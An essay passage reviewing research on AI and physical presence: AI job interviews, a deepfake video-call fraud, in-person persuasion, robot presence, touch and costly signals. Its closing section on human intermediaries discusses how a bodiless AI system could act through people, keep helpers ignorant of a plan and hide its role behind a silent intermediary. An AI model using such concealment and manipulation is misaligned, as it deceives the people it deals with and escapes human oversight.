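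Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a human. Job starts also rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, according to the paper's summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These are relative increases, so if 100 out of 1,000 applicants would have received an offer after a human interview, about 112 would after an AI interview. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired were no less productive.

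Professional recruiters had not expected this. The AI seems to have done better because it interviewed more consistently while still responding to what each applicant said, and so collected more useful information. A human interviewer may forget to ask about night shifts after several calls. This resembles the results on written persuasion, where AI outperformed people mainly by supplying more facts.

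The AI interviewer didn't have to win anyone's attention, because the applicants wanted a job and the firm had authorized it to question them. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, that applicants found it much less natural than a human interviewer, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review its interview notes.

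A second set of recruitment experiments supports the idea that AI interviews collect useful information. In one, *Better Together* (2025) found that about 21% of candidates who finished an AI interview had listed a required programming skill on their CV that the AI judged they lacked. But the paper has no data on how long people stayed in their jobs or how well they worked, so it doesn't replicate Jabarian and Henkel's most impressive findings.

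### A fraud by video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

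The call convinced the employee after the message had failed. This fits the research on political videos, where video mainly helped people believe that something was real. The fraud didn't require much conversational skill, since Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the footage in advance and the fakes hardly interacted with the employee. The employee obeyed because of the impersonated person's position. So a face on a screen can be convincing enough to let a criminal use power granted to someone else.

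We can't tell from one famous success how often such frauds work. Later in 2024, a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive on a call with another Ferrari executive, who asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended. The call then ended. Companies can introduce checks like this very cheaply.

### Being in the room

People often underestimate how much asking in person helps. In *Ask in Person: You're Less Persuasive Than You Think over Email*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2017) had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face or by email. Those who asked in person were 34 times as successful, although both groups had expected to do about equally well. In a 2022 follow-up, the same researchers found that asking in person also worked better than asking by phone or video call.

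Some of the gap exists because people distrust emails from strangers, so the gap would probably be smaller for a sender they knew. An AI system could also send 34 emails for almost nothing. That would make up the difference if it needed somebody to fill in a questionnaire, but not if it needed a particular minister to sign a treaty.

Experiments on voter turnout provide the best-replicated evidence for in-person contact. Gerber and Green (2000) found in New Haven that a canvasser's visit raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people it reached, while calls from a commercial phone bank had no clear effect. In the many similar experiments since then, visits still tend to do better than letters and hurried calls, but the gains are usually smaller than in New Haven. An unhurried phone conversation can come fairly close to a visit.

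*The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that people generally liked robots better, and found them more persuasive, when the robots were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. On a screen, a real robot did no better than an animated character, so being present seems to matter more than having a mechanical body. Li counted how many results went in each direction instead of calculating an average effect, so the review doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

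In one of the best-known of these experiments, by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), a robot asked people to put a pile of books in the bin. More of them did it when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. Leyzberg and colleagues (2012) found that people improved more at solving puzzles when a robot beside them gave advice than when a video of the robot gave the same advice. Most such experiments are short, and many participants have never interacted with a robot, so some of the advantage may wear off.

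People can become attached to robots over many years. Hamada and Gu describe memorial services at a Japanese temple for AIBO robot dogs that nobody could repair any more. The head priest commemorated nearly 900 of them over ten years. A body can help people form an attachment, but it isn't always necessary. Hamada and Gu also mention a woman who held a wedding ceremony in 2025 with a character she had created on ChatGPT.

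### What only a body can do

Some tasks require a body because they involve physical action. A nurse can't turn a patient over in bed by video, and a bodyguard can't stand between a politician and a crowd that way. Someone can make a threat by text, but it only works if the reader believes somebody can carry it out. Eating together only partly requires a body. A chatbot can keep someone company during dinner, but it can't cook for them or taste the food.

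Machines can supply some of the benefits of touch. Packheiser and colleagues (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 137 studies on the health benefits of touch, including massage and holding newborn babies against the skin. Touch from humans improved mental health by 0.58 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.34 for touch from robots or objects such as weighted blankets. For physical health, the averages were nearly the same. So a robot might ease pain about as well as a person does, but provide less comfort.

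In other cases, the body mainly shows who someone is or how much they care. Schroeder and colleagues (2019) found that negotiators who shook hands reached better joint deals, and argued that a handshake signals a willingness to cooperate. A robot's hand may work too. Bevan and Stanton Fraser (2015) had one negotiator take part through a small humanoid robot, and shaking hands with it first also led to better deals for both sides.

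Many signals of commitment work because they are expensive. Suppose a gesture costs c, and is worth g₁ to someone who means it and g₂ to someone who doesn't. It separates the sincere from the insincere when

$$g_2 < c < g_1$$

A friend who spends six hours on a train to come to a funeral gives up a day, which she probably wouldn't do for someone she disliked. An AI system that can write to a million mourners at once gives up almost nothing by writing to one of them, so its letter is much weaker evidence of what it will do later than her trip is. But an AI system could make expensive commitments in other ways, such as leaving a large deposit with a third party and losing it if it broke a contract. This might satisfy a supplier but probably wouldn't help much with someone who is grieving.

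Identity could become a bigger problem for AI as fakes improve. If banks can no longer trust video calls, they may require customers to come in person before moving large sums, which would make a body more valuable than it is now.

### Human intermediaries

An AI system without a body can ask or pay a person to act for it. Staff at Andon Labs, for example, signed the lease for the shop that Luna managed. A person can also speak for a system face to face. In *A Truly Human Interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015), a person listened to a chatbot's replies through an earpiece and repeated them aloud to someone sitting opposite. The vast majority of those who heard the replies this way, and hadn't been told about the chatbot, sensed nothing robotic about the conversation, while people who got the replies as text often did. The chatbots of 2015 were very poor by current standards.

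An AI system that relies on people to act for it loses some control. A human messenger can forget part of the message, ask for more money, or go to the police. Secrecy also gets harder with each extra person. If each of 20 helpers independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system could reduce this risk by not telling its helpers what they are doing. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and both said they had thought they were taking part in a prank show. But police arrested the women within days and soon named several North Korean suspects. Helpers who don't understand a plan also can't adapt it when something goes wrong.

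Trust is a problem too. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players offered less to partners labelled AI, even when told that the AI was acting for a human. A system could avoid this by having its intermediary keep quiet about the AI, but anyone who found out later would have good reason to distrust them both. Even if nobody finds out, people may come to trust the intermediary rather than the system. If the same woman represents an AI system at every meeting for five years, the ministers she deals with will trust her, and she may keep their trust after she stops taking the system's advice.
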